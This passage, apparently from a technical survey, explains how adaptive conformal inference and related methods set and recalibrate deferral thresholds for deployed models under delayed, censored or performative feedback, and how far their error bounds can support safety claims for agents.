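To detect silent changes, the operator can run a separate check by sending the model the same few dozen questions every day and comparing its answers and confidence values with earlier ones. These questions should not come from the calibration set, because repeated use makes leakage more likely. If the values change more than they normally do from day to day, the system should defer until the operator has rescored the calibration questions, which may take only minutes with a fixed answer key.

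## What if the outcomes needed for recalibration come late or never?

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) requires feedback on whether each decision was right before the system makes the next one. In many deployed systems, this feedback arrives late or only for some cases. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Feedback is called censored when the system's own decisions prevent anyone from observing some outcomes, and the damage depends on which outcomes are missing. A question-answering assistant may get a rating for each answer but gets none when it abstains. If a filter lets apparently safe prompts through and sends the rest to a reviewer, feedback is available only for the prompts it held back.

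### When acting reveals the outcome

Under the scalar rule, the error bound still holds if only the deferred cases lack outcomes. A deferral has a loss of 0 whatever the model would have answered, so the operator knows every loss. ACI with γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1 therefore still allows at most 21 wrong actions above αT. Under the set rule, misses can also occur in deferred cases, where the operator cannot see them. Counting only the misses in single-answer sets again gives a bound on wrong actions.

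The operator can't tell which deferrals were unnecessary. If a new model is much better at hard questions, the ratings won't show the improvement while the system keeps deferring those questions. ACI adjusts slowly, because each deferral raises the working level by only 0.0005 until the system answers some of them again. It is faster to have the model answer a random sample of deferred questions and have a person grade the answers without anyone acting on them. Some actions, however, can't be graded unless they are carried out. If a system defers 400 of 1,000 cases and would be wrong in 60% of those 400, acting on a random 1% of the deferred cases adds 2.4 wrong actions per 1,000 cases.

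### Recalibrating on the labeled cases

Computing a new threshold only from the questions an assistant answered can set it too low, because the assistant was more confident on those questions. Suppose it answers the 600 of 1,000 questions on which it is most confident and gets 48 wrong. It would have gotten 240 of the other 400 wrong. With α = 0.1, calibrating on the 600 rated answers permits up to 59 errors. Even the lowest cutoff produces only 48 errors on those questions, so the formula lets the assistant answer everything. On the next 1,000 questions, its acted-and-wrong rate rises from 4.8% to 28.8%. The operator can see the mistake once those answers are rated.

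If the outcomes are visible only for deferred cases, the mistake can stay hidden. Calibrating on the 400 deferred questions permits 39 wrong answers among them, in addition to the 48 that nobody sees. The next calibration uses only the questions that the system still defers, and permits more wrong answers. If half of the newly accepted answers are wrong, the acted-and-wrong rate rises from 4.8% to 8.7% and then to 11.8%. The rate keeps rising even though each calibration appears to meet the 10% target.

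Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. One of their examples was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants release. Some judges release more people than others, so the researchers used lenient judges' cases to learn the outcomes for some of the people a strict judge would have detained. A system with a single fixed cutoff has no more lenient decisions to supply the missing outcomes. Likelihood-ratio weights can't supply them either, because cases on one side of the cutoff have no chance of getting a label. The operator has to give those cases some chance, for instance by auditing a random sample of them.

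### Learning from ratings

The bound on wrong actions counts every deferral as a success. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* instead targets the error rate among answers, and needs only a thumbs up or down for each answer given. This is called bandit feedback because the system gets feedback on the decision it made but not on the alternatives. The questions may depend on everything the system did before, but not on its current random choice.

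For each question, the method draws a cutoff at random from 1,000 evenly spaced values, favoring those with low estimated losses. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of almost 1, and an abstention a loss slightly above α. With one of the cutoffs, the system always abstains, so the best fixed cutoff has an average loss of at most about α per question. If the system's total loss is close to that of the best fixed cutoff, the number of wrong answers can't be much more than α times the number of answers.

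A single rating provides information about many cutoffs. If the model's confidence is 0.8 and the system draws a cutoff of 0.6, every cutoff up to 0.8 would have led to the same answer and rating. If it draws 0.9 and abstains, every cutoff above 0.8 would also have led to an abstention, whose loss is known without a rating. In either case, the method updates every cutoff on the same side of 0.8 as the one drawn, dividing its loss by roughly the probability of drawing a cutoff on that side.

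The guarantee needs a lot of data. With 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the number of wrong answers can still exceed α times the number of answers by about 7.5% of all questions. If the target error rate α is 10%, the actual rate could be 17.5% when the system answers every question and about 24% when it answers half. Reducing the 7.5% to 1% takes about 1.7 million questions.

The experiments tested GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B on questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. In streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% target, the error rate among answers was 7.0 to 8.4% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions, and 11.1 to 13.8% when four-fifths did. Among the Natural Questions answers in these streams, it was always about 16 to 21%, because the guarantee covers only the whole stream. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions, abstention lowered the error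 rate from 19% to about 11%. Another language model rated the answers, and it disagreed with human graders on 8.3% of a sample of about 4,300. That is nearly as large as the 10% target, so human graders could find quite different error rates.

### When the answer is visible only inside the set

Sometimes the system receives the correct answer only if its prediction set contains it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, give the example of a document search tool, where a user can point to the right document only if it is on the list returned. Their algorithm sets thresholds from this feedback, and on average it does almost as well as the best conformal predictor, with the gap shrinking to zero over time. The analysis assumes that all cases come from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback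 via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption.

ACI works without changes if the user reports that the document is missing, because the update uses only whether the set missed. Calibration is harder, because the scores of missed answers are unknown and are the highest ones. If the operator leaves them out and sets the next threshold at the 90th percentile of the rest, coverage drops from 90% to 81%, and to 73% the next time. The operator should instead enter each miss as an infinite score. If misses exceed 10%, the threshold then becomes infinite and the system returns full sets, which reveal the missing scores.

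### Calibrating for the cases the system acts on

Under the set rule, misses can concentrate in single-answer sets, so ACI may meet its overall target and still make too many errors on the cases the system acts on. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy called OnlineSCI, which updates the threshold only after cases that the system selects for action, so it needs no outcomes for the others. The update steps shrink as the system selects more cases. OnlineSCI guarantees a limit on the share of errors among selected cases for any data sequence. If the data come from one distribution and some further conditions hold, the chance of error on each selected case also approaches the target. But this second result has an unavoidable probability of failure if the threshold itself determines which cases the system selects.

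If the data are exchangeable, an operator can also calibrate on earlier cases that resemble the selected one. Sale and Ramdas found an error in one such method, which Bao and colleagues published in 2024. The method keeps an earlier case if the selection rule in force at that time would have treated the new case the same way. This check isn't enough, because it compares each earlier case only with the new one. If the new case traded places with one of the kept cases, the others might not match the case now in the last position, and the method would choose a different calibration set.

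The strict correction, which compares cases under every earlier rule, can leave too few calibration cases, so Sale and Ramdas also offer three alternatives. One checks only the most recent rules and cases, along with the data from before deployment. Another calibrates only on data from before deployment, which is safe, but the calibration set never grows. The last builds one prediction set with this second method and one with the strict correction, and keeps the answers that appear in both. The guarantees for all of these methods require the selection rule to depend only on past decisions, not on past outcomes, so they don't apply to a cutoff that ACI moves after each observed error.

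### When acting hides the outcome

The prompt filter is worse off because it receives outcomes only when it defers. A deferral can't be a wrong action, so ACI never records an error. The working level therefore never falls, even if the system is wrong every time it acts.

Random audits restore a bound. The operator checks each action with probability p, independently of everything else, and divides each error found by p:

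α_{t+1} = min(1, α_t + γ(α − a_t · err_t / p)),

where a_t is 1 if the operator audits case t and 0 otherwise. An error has probability p of being counted, and then counts 1/p times, so on average it counts once. By the same argument as for ordinary ACI, the working level never drops below −γ(1/p − α), which gives

expected number of wrong actions ≤ αT + α_1/γ + 1/p − α.

The table shows the result for γ = 0.005 and α_1 = 0.1.

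| Share of actions audited | Drop in level per error found | Average number of errors until one is found | Limit on expected excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0045 | 1 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.0245 | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 0.0995 | 20 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.4995 | 100 | 120 |

When 5% of cases are audited, an error found on the first case lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.0005. Usually the level has risen a little by the time the first error is found, so the system starts to defer only after a second. If the model suddenly fails on every case, the system makes about 40 errors on average before it starts to defer. In 1 in 20 such failures, it makes more than 93, because the bound holds only on average over the audits.

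Rare audits also make the threshold fluctuate more, even when nothing has changed. Under the approximation used for ACI with complete feedback, the standard deviation of the level rises from 1.5 percentage points to about 7. With a target of 10%, the level would often reach zero, and the system would then defer on everything. A step size about 22 times smaller would bring the fluctuation back to 1.5 points but would raise the limit on expected excess errors from 40 to about 460.

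An automatic grader can reduce the noise. The operator uses the grader's verdict for every action and corrects it when an audit gives a different result, dividing the correction by p. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests human audits used this way, including schemes that audit uncertain cases more often and divide each correction by that case's audit probability. These schemes set a minimum probability because it must never be zero. With 5% audits and a grader that is wrong in 4% of cases, the standard deviation of the level falls from 7 points to about 4.6. The limit of 40 still holds, because an error the grader misses has the same effect as before when an audit finds it.

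*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar correction to adjust the threshold directly. It divides the whole update by p, so audited successes count more too, and the threshold doesn't change when there is no audit. Applied to ACI's level with 5% audits, this rule lowers the level by 0.09 after an audited error and raises it by 0.01 after an audited success. Zhao and colleagues state their coverage bound for every run, but their proof averages over which labels the system sees. The bound can hold only in expectation, because the threshold would never move in a run that happened to have no audits. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes the bound as holding in expectation.

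In a test on Amazon's stock price with only 10% of prices revealed, the weighted update kept coverage near 90% with small and medium steps, but large steps produced very wide intervals. Zhao and colleagues also used the update for a robot arm that learns to wipe a surface from a person's demonstrations. The robot asks for help when its interval is wide, and the person may step in at other times. When the person changed from straight strokes to zigzags, the robot asked for help more often and learned the new motion faster than with an earlier method.

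The correction requires the operator to know how likely each error is to be found. An operator who relies on real people to find errors probably doesn't know this, since people tend to step in when something looks wrong and may overlook subtle mistakes. User complaints have the same problem. If users report one error in ten and the operator assumes they report half, the true error rate can be five times the target.

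### Learning only from random queries

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must either return a prediction set or ask for the correct answer, but can't do both, so it never sees whether the sets it returned were right. The paper's method, OCPQ, asks with a fixed probability ε, regardless of the input. OCPQ uses each answer to check which of a fixed list of thresholds would have covered that case. It scores every threshold on this, with a small penalty for larger thresholds, and divides by ε to make up for the cases it didn't ask about. It then draws its next threshold at random, favoring those with the best record.

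For T cases, M thresholds and ε = T^(−1/3), the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where β is a setting the operator chooses. Every query counts as a miss, so coverage among the sets the system actually returns is higher. But the shortfall shrinks slowly. With 32 thresholds it is 23 percentage points for about 8,600 cases and still 4.7 points for a million. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing queries adaptively can't improve the guarantee in the worst case. It also assumes a data stream fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who respond to the system's decisions.

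In practice, OCPQ did better than its bound. Skalse and colleagues tested it on prompts that a small language model sorts into "safe" or one of 13 kinds of risk. The model was trained only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy was 79% on those and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard. On the rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ covered 72% of cases with an average of three labels per set. With 8 thresholds, it covered 78% but averaged almost six labels. ACI, which received every label, produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small given that OCPQ received only about 5% of the labels. However, a set that contains "safe" and two kinds of risk doesn't settle whether to let the prompt through.

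### When outcomes arrive late

If every outcome arrives eventually, the long-run error rate still approaches the target, but errors accumulate before the first correction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes an update in which the outcome of case t changes the level for case t + τ. With τ = 1, this is ordinary ACI. With τ = 50, the level for case 51 depends on the outcome of case 1, and the level for case 52 depends on the outcome of case 2. The system is in effect running 50 separate copies of ACI, each handling every fiftieth case.

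The bound on the long-run error rate is therefore 50 times as large. With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the error rate can differ from its target by up to 9,050/T, which is 90 percentage points after 10,000 cases. The tighter limit on too many errors allows 50 × 21 = 1,050 excess errors, or 10.5 points over the same 10,000 cases. If the model fails completely, each copy makes 23 errors before it defers, for a total of 1,150 errors in a row.

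A single shared level responds faster because the operator updates it as soon as each outcome arrives. With τ = 50, the system can make an error only if the outcomes up to 50 cases earlier left the level above 0. It can have made at most 50 errors since then, including this one, so the excess stays below 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65. Starting from a level of 0.1, it can make at most 72 errors in a row. But the late outcomes then push the level far below zero, and the system defers for about 450 cases before it acts again.

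El Halabi and Brandt also extend a result of Gibbs and Candès to bound how far the miss rate for a single case can be from the target. The bound depends on how much the ideal level changes over τ cases, and the step size that minimizes it grows with the delay. If the ideal level drifts steadily in one direction, the best step for a delay of 50 cases is about seven times as large as the best step without a delay.

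How much a delay matters also depends on how quickly old errors lose relevance. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay τ with a memory length L, the number of cases after which the correlation between forecasting errors falls to 0.37. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, L is about 20, and after a delay of 40 the correlation is 0.13. In their simulations, τ/L predicted performance well for errors of this type, but less well when the size of the errors fluctuated or the data switched between states.

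An operator can avoid the extra errors by counting every action as wrong until its outcome shows it was right. The true number of errors never exceeds this count, so the limit of 21 excess errors always holds, whatever the delay. However, the system defers more often. It can take at most 23 actions in a row from a level of 0.1 before it has to wait for outcomes or defer. With a delay of 50 cases, it would need a level of about 0.25 in reserve to act on every case. If no outcomes ever arrive, it can act on only about one case in ten, which keeps the acted-and-wrong rate near 10% even if every action is wrong.

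## What if the threshold changes the inputs the system receives?

A threshold can cause the shift that the operator is trying to correct. If an assistant defers on a question, the user may rephrase it until the assistant answers. Suppose the assistant defers on a certain kind of hard question 70% of the time, independently for each phrasing. After three phrasings, it has answered 66% of these questions instead of 30%. Users may also split a request into parts. If the assistant gets 5% of the parts wrong, independently, an answer assembled from five parts contains an error 23% of the time, even though the error rate for each part is well within a 10% target.

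Users may take their hard cases elsewhere, or send more once the system starts to accept them. The people who handle deferred cases may also become less careful as the queue grows. A similar problem in hospitals is called alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many computer warnings start to dismiss them.

The operator of a particular assistant can only guess the size of these effects until they measure it. Feedback is certain, however, when a system's actions determine what it sees next. A robot that puts a bowl in the wrong place changes the scene it must act on next, and a program that designs proteins determines which proteins the laboratory will test. Studies of how credit applicants or road users react to a model mostly simulate those reactions.

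### Stable and best thresholds

Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They treat the data distribution as a function of the deployed model. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the data that model would produce. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo described stability as optimality that cannot be refuted with the model's own data.

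The optimal model's loss is never higher than a stable model's, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes. It can be much lower, according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021).

A deferral threshold is stable if recalibrating on the cases it attracts gives the same threshold again. A system may have more than one stable threshold. In the running example, a threshold misses 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, or 10% overall when a tenth of the traffic is hard. A stricter threshold that misses a third as many cases in each group also misses 10% overall when half of the traffic is hard. If the stricter threshold defers on so many easy questions that users stop asking them, leaving exactly this even mix, then both thresholds are stable.

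The lenient threshold is better because it meets the same target with fewer deferrals. But an operator using the strict one wouldn't learn this from their data. On the current traffic the lenient threshold would miss 30% of cases, so every recalibration produces the strict one again. To find out, the operator would have to try the lenient threshold and accept a high miss rate until the easy questions came back.

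### A recalibration loop

Repeated recalibration may also fail to reach a stable threshold. Let λ be a cutoff on confidence, so a higher λ means more deferral, and suppose 0.6 is stable. With a stricter cutoff, users take their hard questions elsewhere, and the remaining questions are easy enough for a cutoff below 0.6. With a more lenient one, hard questions pour in and the next calibration returns a cutoff above 0.6. A simple model of this loop is

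λ_{k+1} = 0.6 − b(λ_k − 0.6),

where b measures how strongly users respond. The table starts from a cutoff of 0.7.

| Recalibrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.625 | 0.588 | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| b = 1.2 | 0.700 | 0.480 | 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.807 | 0.351 | 0.899 |

The cutoff settles at 0.6 when b = 0.5, but when b = 1.2 its swings grow with each recalibration. The eighth recalibration gives a cutoff of 1.03, which is above any possible confidence, so the system defers on everything. Each cutoff is correct for the data used to compute it, so larger calibration samples wouldn't help.

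Moving only halfway to each new value helps. Each recalibration then multiplies the distance from 0.6 by 1 − (1 + b)/2, which is −0.1 for b = 1.2, so the cutoff goes from 0.7 to 0.59 and then to 0.601. Half steps don't work if users respond in a way that reinforces the change, as when a strict threshold leads them to stop asking easy questions. With b = −1.2, full steps multiply the distance by 1.2, and half steps still multiply it by 1.1.

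*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives conditions under which such a loop converges for a controller whose caution affects how nearby agents move. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, the paper's repeated recalibration improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

### When the system chooses its own inputs

If the operator knows how past data determine the next input, they can correct for the feedback before any new outcomes arrive. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this setting feedback covariate shift. In its main example, an engineer measures the brightness of n proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to design a brighter one. The relation between a protein and its brightness stays the same, but the measurements influence which protein comes next.

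Ordinary likelihood-ratio weights assume that the new inputs come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the old data. The proof behind those weights considers each of the n+1 cases as the possible new one. Under feedback, if case i had been the new one, the model would have trained on the other n cases and might have favored different designs. The weight of case i is therefore proportional to

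(probability that a model trained on the other n cases leads to input i) / (frequency of input i in the original data).

For each old case, the other n cases include the newly designed protein, whose brightness is unknown. The method therefore repeats the calculation for every candidate brightness and keeps the values whose scores are within the weighted quantile. This set contains the true brightness with probability at least 1 − α, whatever model the engineer uses.

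The calculation can require training a separate model for each combination of case and candidate value. With 96 measured proteins and the 111 candidate values that Fannjiang and colleagues used, it would require 10,767 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, a formula reduces the number to 97. Another option is to set aside separate calibration data, so that once the model is fixed, its designs don't depend on the calibration cases and ordinary likelihood-ratio weights are valid. But the dependence returns if inputs respond to a threshold computed from those cases.

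All these versions need the probability of choosing each input. The engineer can calculate it from the design procedure, or estimate it by running the procedure many times in simulation. An operator can't do either for users whose reactions they don't know.

When a system chooses inputs over several rounds, each choice depends on all the earlier results. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that a weighted threshold remains valid if the weights account for every order in which the cases could have occurred. For each order, they multiply the probabilities that the system would have chosen its inputs. With 32 initial cases and five rounds, the exact calculation has about 52 million terms (33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37). Using only the probabilities from the last two rounds reduces this to 1,332 terms (36 × 37), but the guarantee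 no longer applies exactly.

In a protein-design test of this size, the two-round version stayed above its coverage target in all five rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round weights did not. In another test, a model repeatedly selected cases for labeling, favoring those with uncertain predictions. A three-round version maintained coverage for 70 rounds, but adaptive conformal inference (ACI) did not. ACI's long-run bound doesn't rule out this loss of coverage, because with a 10% error target and γ = 0.005 it allows up to 28 errors in 70 cases. With a neural network, however, the weighted method produced infinite intervals for some designed proteins.

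An agent can also limit the shift it causes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy, a way of choosing actions that keeps expected loss at or below α. They combine it with a newer policy that should earn more reward but may be unsafe. The combined policy caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the new policy gives an action 40%, the safe policy gives it 10%, and β is 2, the action's probability is cut to 20% before rescaling. The method raises β until the weighted loss on past data, plus a worst-case allowance for the next case, would exceed α.

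The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β from replacing one calibration case. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the bound is 14.5%. It requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. In a test modeled on molecular design, a small language model without the cap soon proposed infeasible sequences more than 80% of the time. The method kept this risk under control, and the results even improved slightly when the tolerance was above 60%, though few safety applications could accept such a tolerance. The method also assumes that the environment doesn't change, so it corrects for changes in the agent's behavior but not for users who adapt to it.

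*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adjusts the threshold for robot controllers without using weights. After each policy update, it adds an offset to the old threshold, based on a bound on how much the update can raise any score. The operator has to know this bound.

### When people respond

For human reactions, the operator may at least be able to bound how strong they are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold so strict that the loss is zero, then relax it in steps. At each step, they collect outcomes under the current threshold and move to the most lenient λ that satisfies

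measured loss at λ + sampling margin + τ(λ_current − λ) ≤ α.

The last term allows for people's response to the change in threshold. The operator must choose a τ at least as large as the fastest rate at which the loss distribution can change with the threshold. Suppose α = 0.1, τ = 1 and the current threshold is 0.90. Moving to 0.85 makes the last term 1 × 0.05, or 5%. If a threshold of 0.85 would give a loss of 3% on the current cases and the sampling margin is 2%, the total is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10%. This equals α, so the step is just small enough.

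With a chosen probability, such as 90%, every threshold the procedure uses keeps its loss within α on the data that threshold produces. The final threshold's loss is also at most a set amount below α, so the threshold is not too cautious. Li and colleagues tested this on credit applications, which a model either approved automatically or sent to a person. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for approval. The procedure kept its loss within the target when τ exceeded the estimated rate of 1.38. The target allowed up to 30% of all applicants to be approved automatically and then fall seriously behind on payments. This is loose, since only half of the applicants in the data fell seriously behind.

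This procedure never makes the threshold stricter, so it can't respond if applicants later find a new way around the threshold. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead aims for coverage that holds even when people try to manipulate their inputs. It assumes that they can change the inputs but not the correct answer.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies coverage once retraining has reached a stable model. It measures feedback by L, a limit on how far the data distribution can move, in total-variation distance, per unit of change in the model. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the borrower's chance of repaying, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. If credit scores run from 0 to 1, an effect of 20 percentage points and a highest density of 2 give an L of 0.4.

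Feedback amplifies estimation errors. Suppose an outcome has probability a + Lθ when the model predicts θ. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L), so an error of one percentage point in a becomes 2 points when L = 0.5 and 10 points when L = 0.9. Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so matching the accuracy possible without feedback takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9.

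If L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment without returning only full sets in some of them. Their proof compares an environment where the outcome is always slightly more likely than the model predicts with one where it is always slightly less likely. Retraining drives the prediction close to 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second, but for any sample size the difference between the environments can be too small to detect. This is a worst-case result, and some strong feedback loops are still manageable. The loop with b = 1.2, for example, settled with half steps because users pushed back against each change. The value of L also depends on the measure of distance between models, so an estimate near 1 needs careful interpretation.

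Another test of the method used credit data with simulated manipulation. As the manipulation grew stronger, coverage from a threshold calibrated on old data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage near 90%, but with wider intervals. The theoretical guarantee applies only once retraining reaches the stable point, so it doesn't limit errors in earlier rounds.

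### What ACI still guarantees

With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the number of wrong actions under ACI is at most αT + 21. This limit holds for every sequence of cases, however strongly users react to each change in the threshold, as long as the operator learns whether each action was right.

The limit does not restrict how often the system defers. If users end up sending only questions that the model gets wrong, the system meets a 10% target by deferring on about nine in ten of them and answering the rest incorrectly.

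ACI's guarantee also allows the error rate to oscillate. Suppose users bring hard cases after a lenient week and take them elsewhere after a strict one. A system that handles 200 cases a week could then make 40 wrong actions one week and none the next, indefinitely. The number of excess errors would alternate between 20 and 0, which is within the limit.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of the people who review deferred cases. Suppose an operator lowers the target from 10% to 4%, and deferrals rise from 200 to 600 per 1,000 cases. The system's wrong actions fall from 100 to 40. But if the heavier load raises the reviewers' error rate from 5% to 20%, their errors increase from 10 to 120, and total errors rise from 110 to 160.

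Adding reviewers' errors to the loss would reveal the problem, but the proof would no longer apply because it requires deferral to be a safe setting. An operator can instead measure reviewers' accuracy by mixing cases with known answers into their queue. If the queue is full, the system should decline new cases rather than act on them.

### Why hindsight misleads

Many online methods have a regret bound, which limits how much their total loss can exceed that of the best fixed threshold on the same cases. But if the threshold affects the inputs, the system would have received different cases under a different threshold. In the example with two stable thresholds, the lenient one would have missed 30% of the cases recorded under the strict one. If the operator had used the lenient one from the start, it would have missed 10%. A method can therefore compare well with every fixed threshold on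 the recorded cases and still stay at the worse of the two.

In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares a method's results with those it would have had if it had made the same choice every time. They proved that no algorithm that sees only the results of its own choices can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory.

The comparison with a system that always defers is still meaningful, because that system's loss doesn't depend on its inputs. The abstention method that learns from thumbs-up ratings relies on this comparison, so its limit on wrong answers holds even if users change what they ask in response to the threshold. But with a different threshold, users might have asked easier questions and the system might have answered far more of them.

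## Can a long-run error rate support a safety claim for a deployed agent?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An operator who runs an agent under adaptive conformal inference (ACI) might want to base such an argument on the long-run bound. With a 10% target, a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the agent takes at most αT + 21 wrong actions in T decisions, however the data change. Getting from this count to the claim that the agent is safe takes six premises:

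- The average loss is bounded, and the loss measures the harm that the operator cares about.
- The operator observes the outcome of every action.
- Errors are comparable in cost.
- The operator can recover from each error.
- Deferring does no harm.
- The deployment is long enough for the average to matter.

All six are plausible for an assistant that sorts email into folders, because users notice a misfiled message and move it back. Most are doubtful for an agent that can change a company's records or drive a vehicle.

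### Which loss the bound covers

ACI bounds the loss the operator chooses, which may be only loosely related to harm. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines ACI with a safety filter, a program that checks each action a controller proposes and switches to a cautious backup controller if the action looks dangerous. The filter uses a learned estimate of how close the vehicle will come to an obstacle if it acts as safely as possible from then on. After each step, the filter makes a new estimate from a new camera image. If the old estimate was more optimistic than the new one by more than the current margin, ACI counts a miss and tends to widen the margin.

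In the long run, the main controller's actions bring the estimated safety below the required level in at most a share α of all steps. The bound doesn't cover the vehicle's true safety. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee, and they don't certify the backup controller. They argue that errors in the estimate probably become more common when real safety declines, and that a low estimate doesn't make a collision inevitable. The bound doesn't imply their further claim that at least 1 − α of the main controller's own steps meet the requirement. If the backup drives for 463 of 1,000 steps and α is 0.1, up to 100 violations could fall on the other 537 steps, or 19% of them.

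In one test, a simulated car had to reach a goal past two obstacles, with a target error rate of 20% (α = 0.2). When noise disturbed its speed and steering, the estimated safety was too low in an average of 2.4 of 612 steps with ACI, 3.4 of 599 with a fixed-threshold filter and 17.8 of 607 with no filter. ACI helped, but the guarantee doesn't explain why, because the car met the 20% target even without a filter, with a rate of 2.9%. In a harder environment, the estimate was too low in 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACI at a 10% target. The results of both tests are based on the learned safety estimate and don't include collisions with obstacles.

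The feedback in this system also comes from the model that made the first estimate. If the model doesn't detect a glass door as an obstacle, both estimates will be too high and ACI will record no miss.

### Errors per step and errors per task

*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied ACI to a robot that has to keep a different distance from each kind of object, such as more from a person than from a sofa. For each nearby object, the robot computes a set of possible labels and keeps the largest distance that any of them requires. A stronger model or a person supplies the correct labels a moment later. A step counts as a miss if the correct label for any nearby object was outside its set.

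In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, just above the 90% target. The robot still came too close to an object in five of the trials, and it completed its task in only 14. These results are compatible because coverage is an average over steps, and each trial has many steps. If every step had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps would be 88%. Many misses do no harm, since the robot may not be going near the object, but an operator who promises safe trips still needs an error rate per trip.

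Wang and colleagues prove their coverage results only for objects whose labels are already in the robot's dictionary, which starts empty. When no known label fits an object, the prediction set is empty and the robot keeps no extra distance from the object, which makes the robot least careful around unfamiliar objects.

The larger test used 2,195 simulated trips through scanned buildings. A robot that knew only the locations of obstacles came too close in 25.5% of trips. Acting on the most likely label reduced this to 13.1%, and *CoSMO* reduced it to 9.8%. When an object detector replaced the perfect labels, *CoSMO*'s rate was 10.5%. Imperfect labels did little damage here, which is fairly good support for the premise that the operator observes outcomes. But Wang and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only as reliable as the labels. A robot can also check an object's label within half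 a second, whereas an error in a contract or a program may stay hidden for months.

### Errors of unequal cost

Suppose two office agents each take 1,000 actions. One makes ten typing errors, while the other makes nine and deletes a customer database. Both have an error rate of 1%. ACI also lowers the working level by the same amount, about 0.005, after the deletion as after a typing error.

*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this severity-blindness. Its method scores the harm of each miss as c, between 0 and 1, and counts the miss as 1 + βc misses, where the operator chooses β. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and β = 9, a miss with c = 1 lowers the level by 0.0495, compared with 0.0045 under ordinary ACI. Starting from a level of 0.1, at most three such misses can occur in a row, compared with 23 under ordinary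 ACI.

The long-run share of harmful steps is then at most α, and the average of c per step is at most α/β. Because c never exceeds 1, the second bound tightens to α/(1 + β), which is 0.01 in the example. Over 10,000 steps, that still allows the equivalent of 100 deleted databases. With β = 999, a single deletion would use up the whole allowance for 10,000 steps, and the system would spend roughly the next 9,800 in its most cautious mode. But the method becomes more cautious only after the first deletion, so that database would already be lost.

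Wu and colleagues tested four simulated control problems in which better performance brings the system closer to its safety limits. They give detailed results for one, a car that has to climb out of a valley.

| Method and target | Steps outside the limits | Average cost per step | Task score, scaled (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACI, α = 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI, α = 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
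| Ordinary ACI, α = 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |

At equal α, the cost-aware version is much safer and slightly worse at its task. But ordinary ACI with a 1% target beats it on all three measures, so on this problem the operator could have gotten the same benefit by choosing a stricter target. A simulation in which the system's dynamics changed gives stronger evidence for the cost-aware version, which recovered after one violation, while ordinary ACI had ten in the same period.

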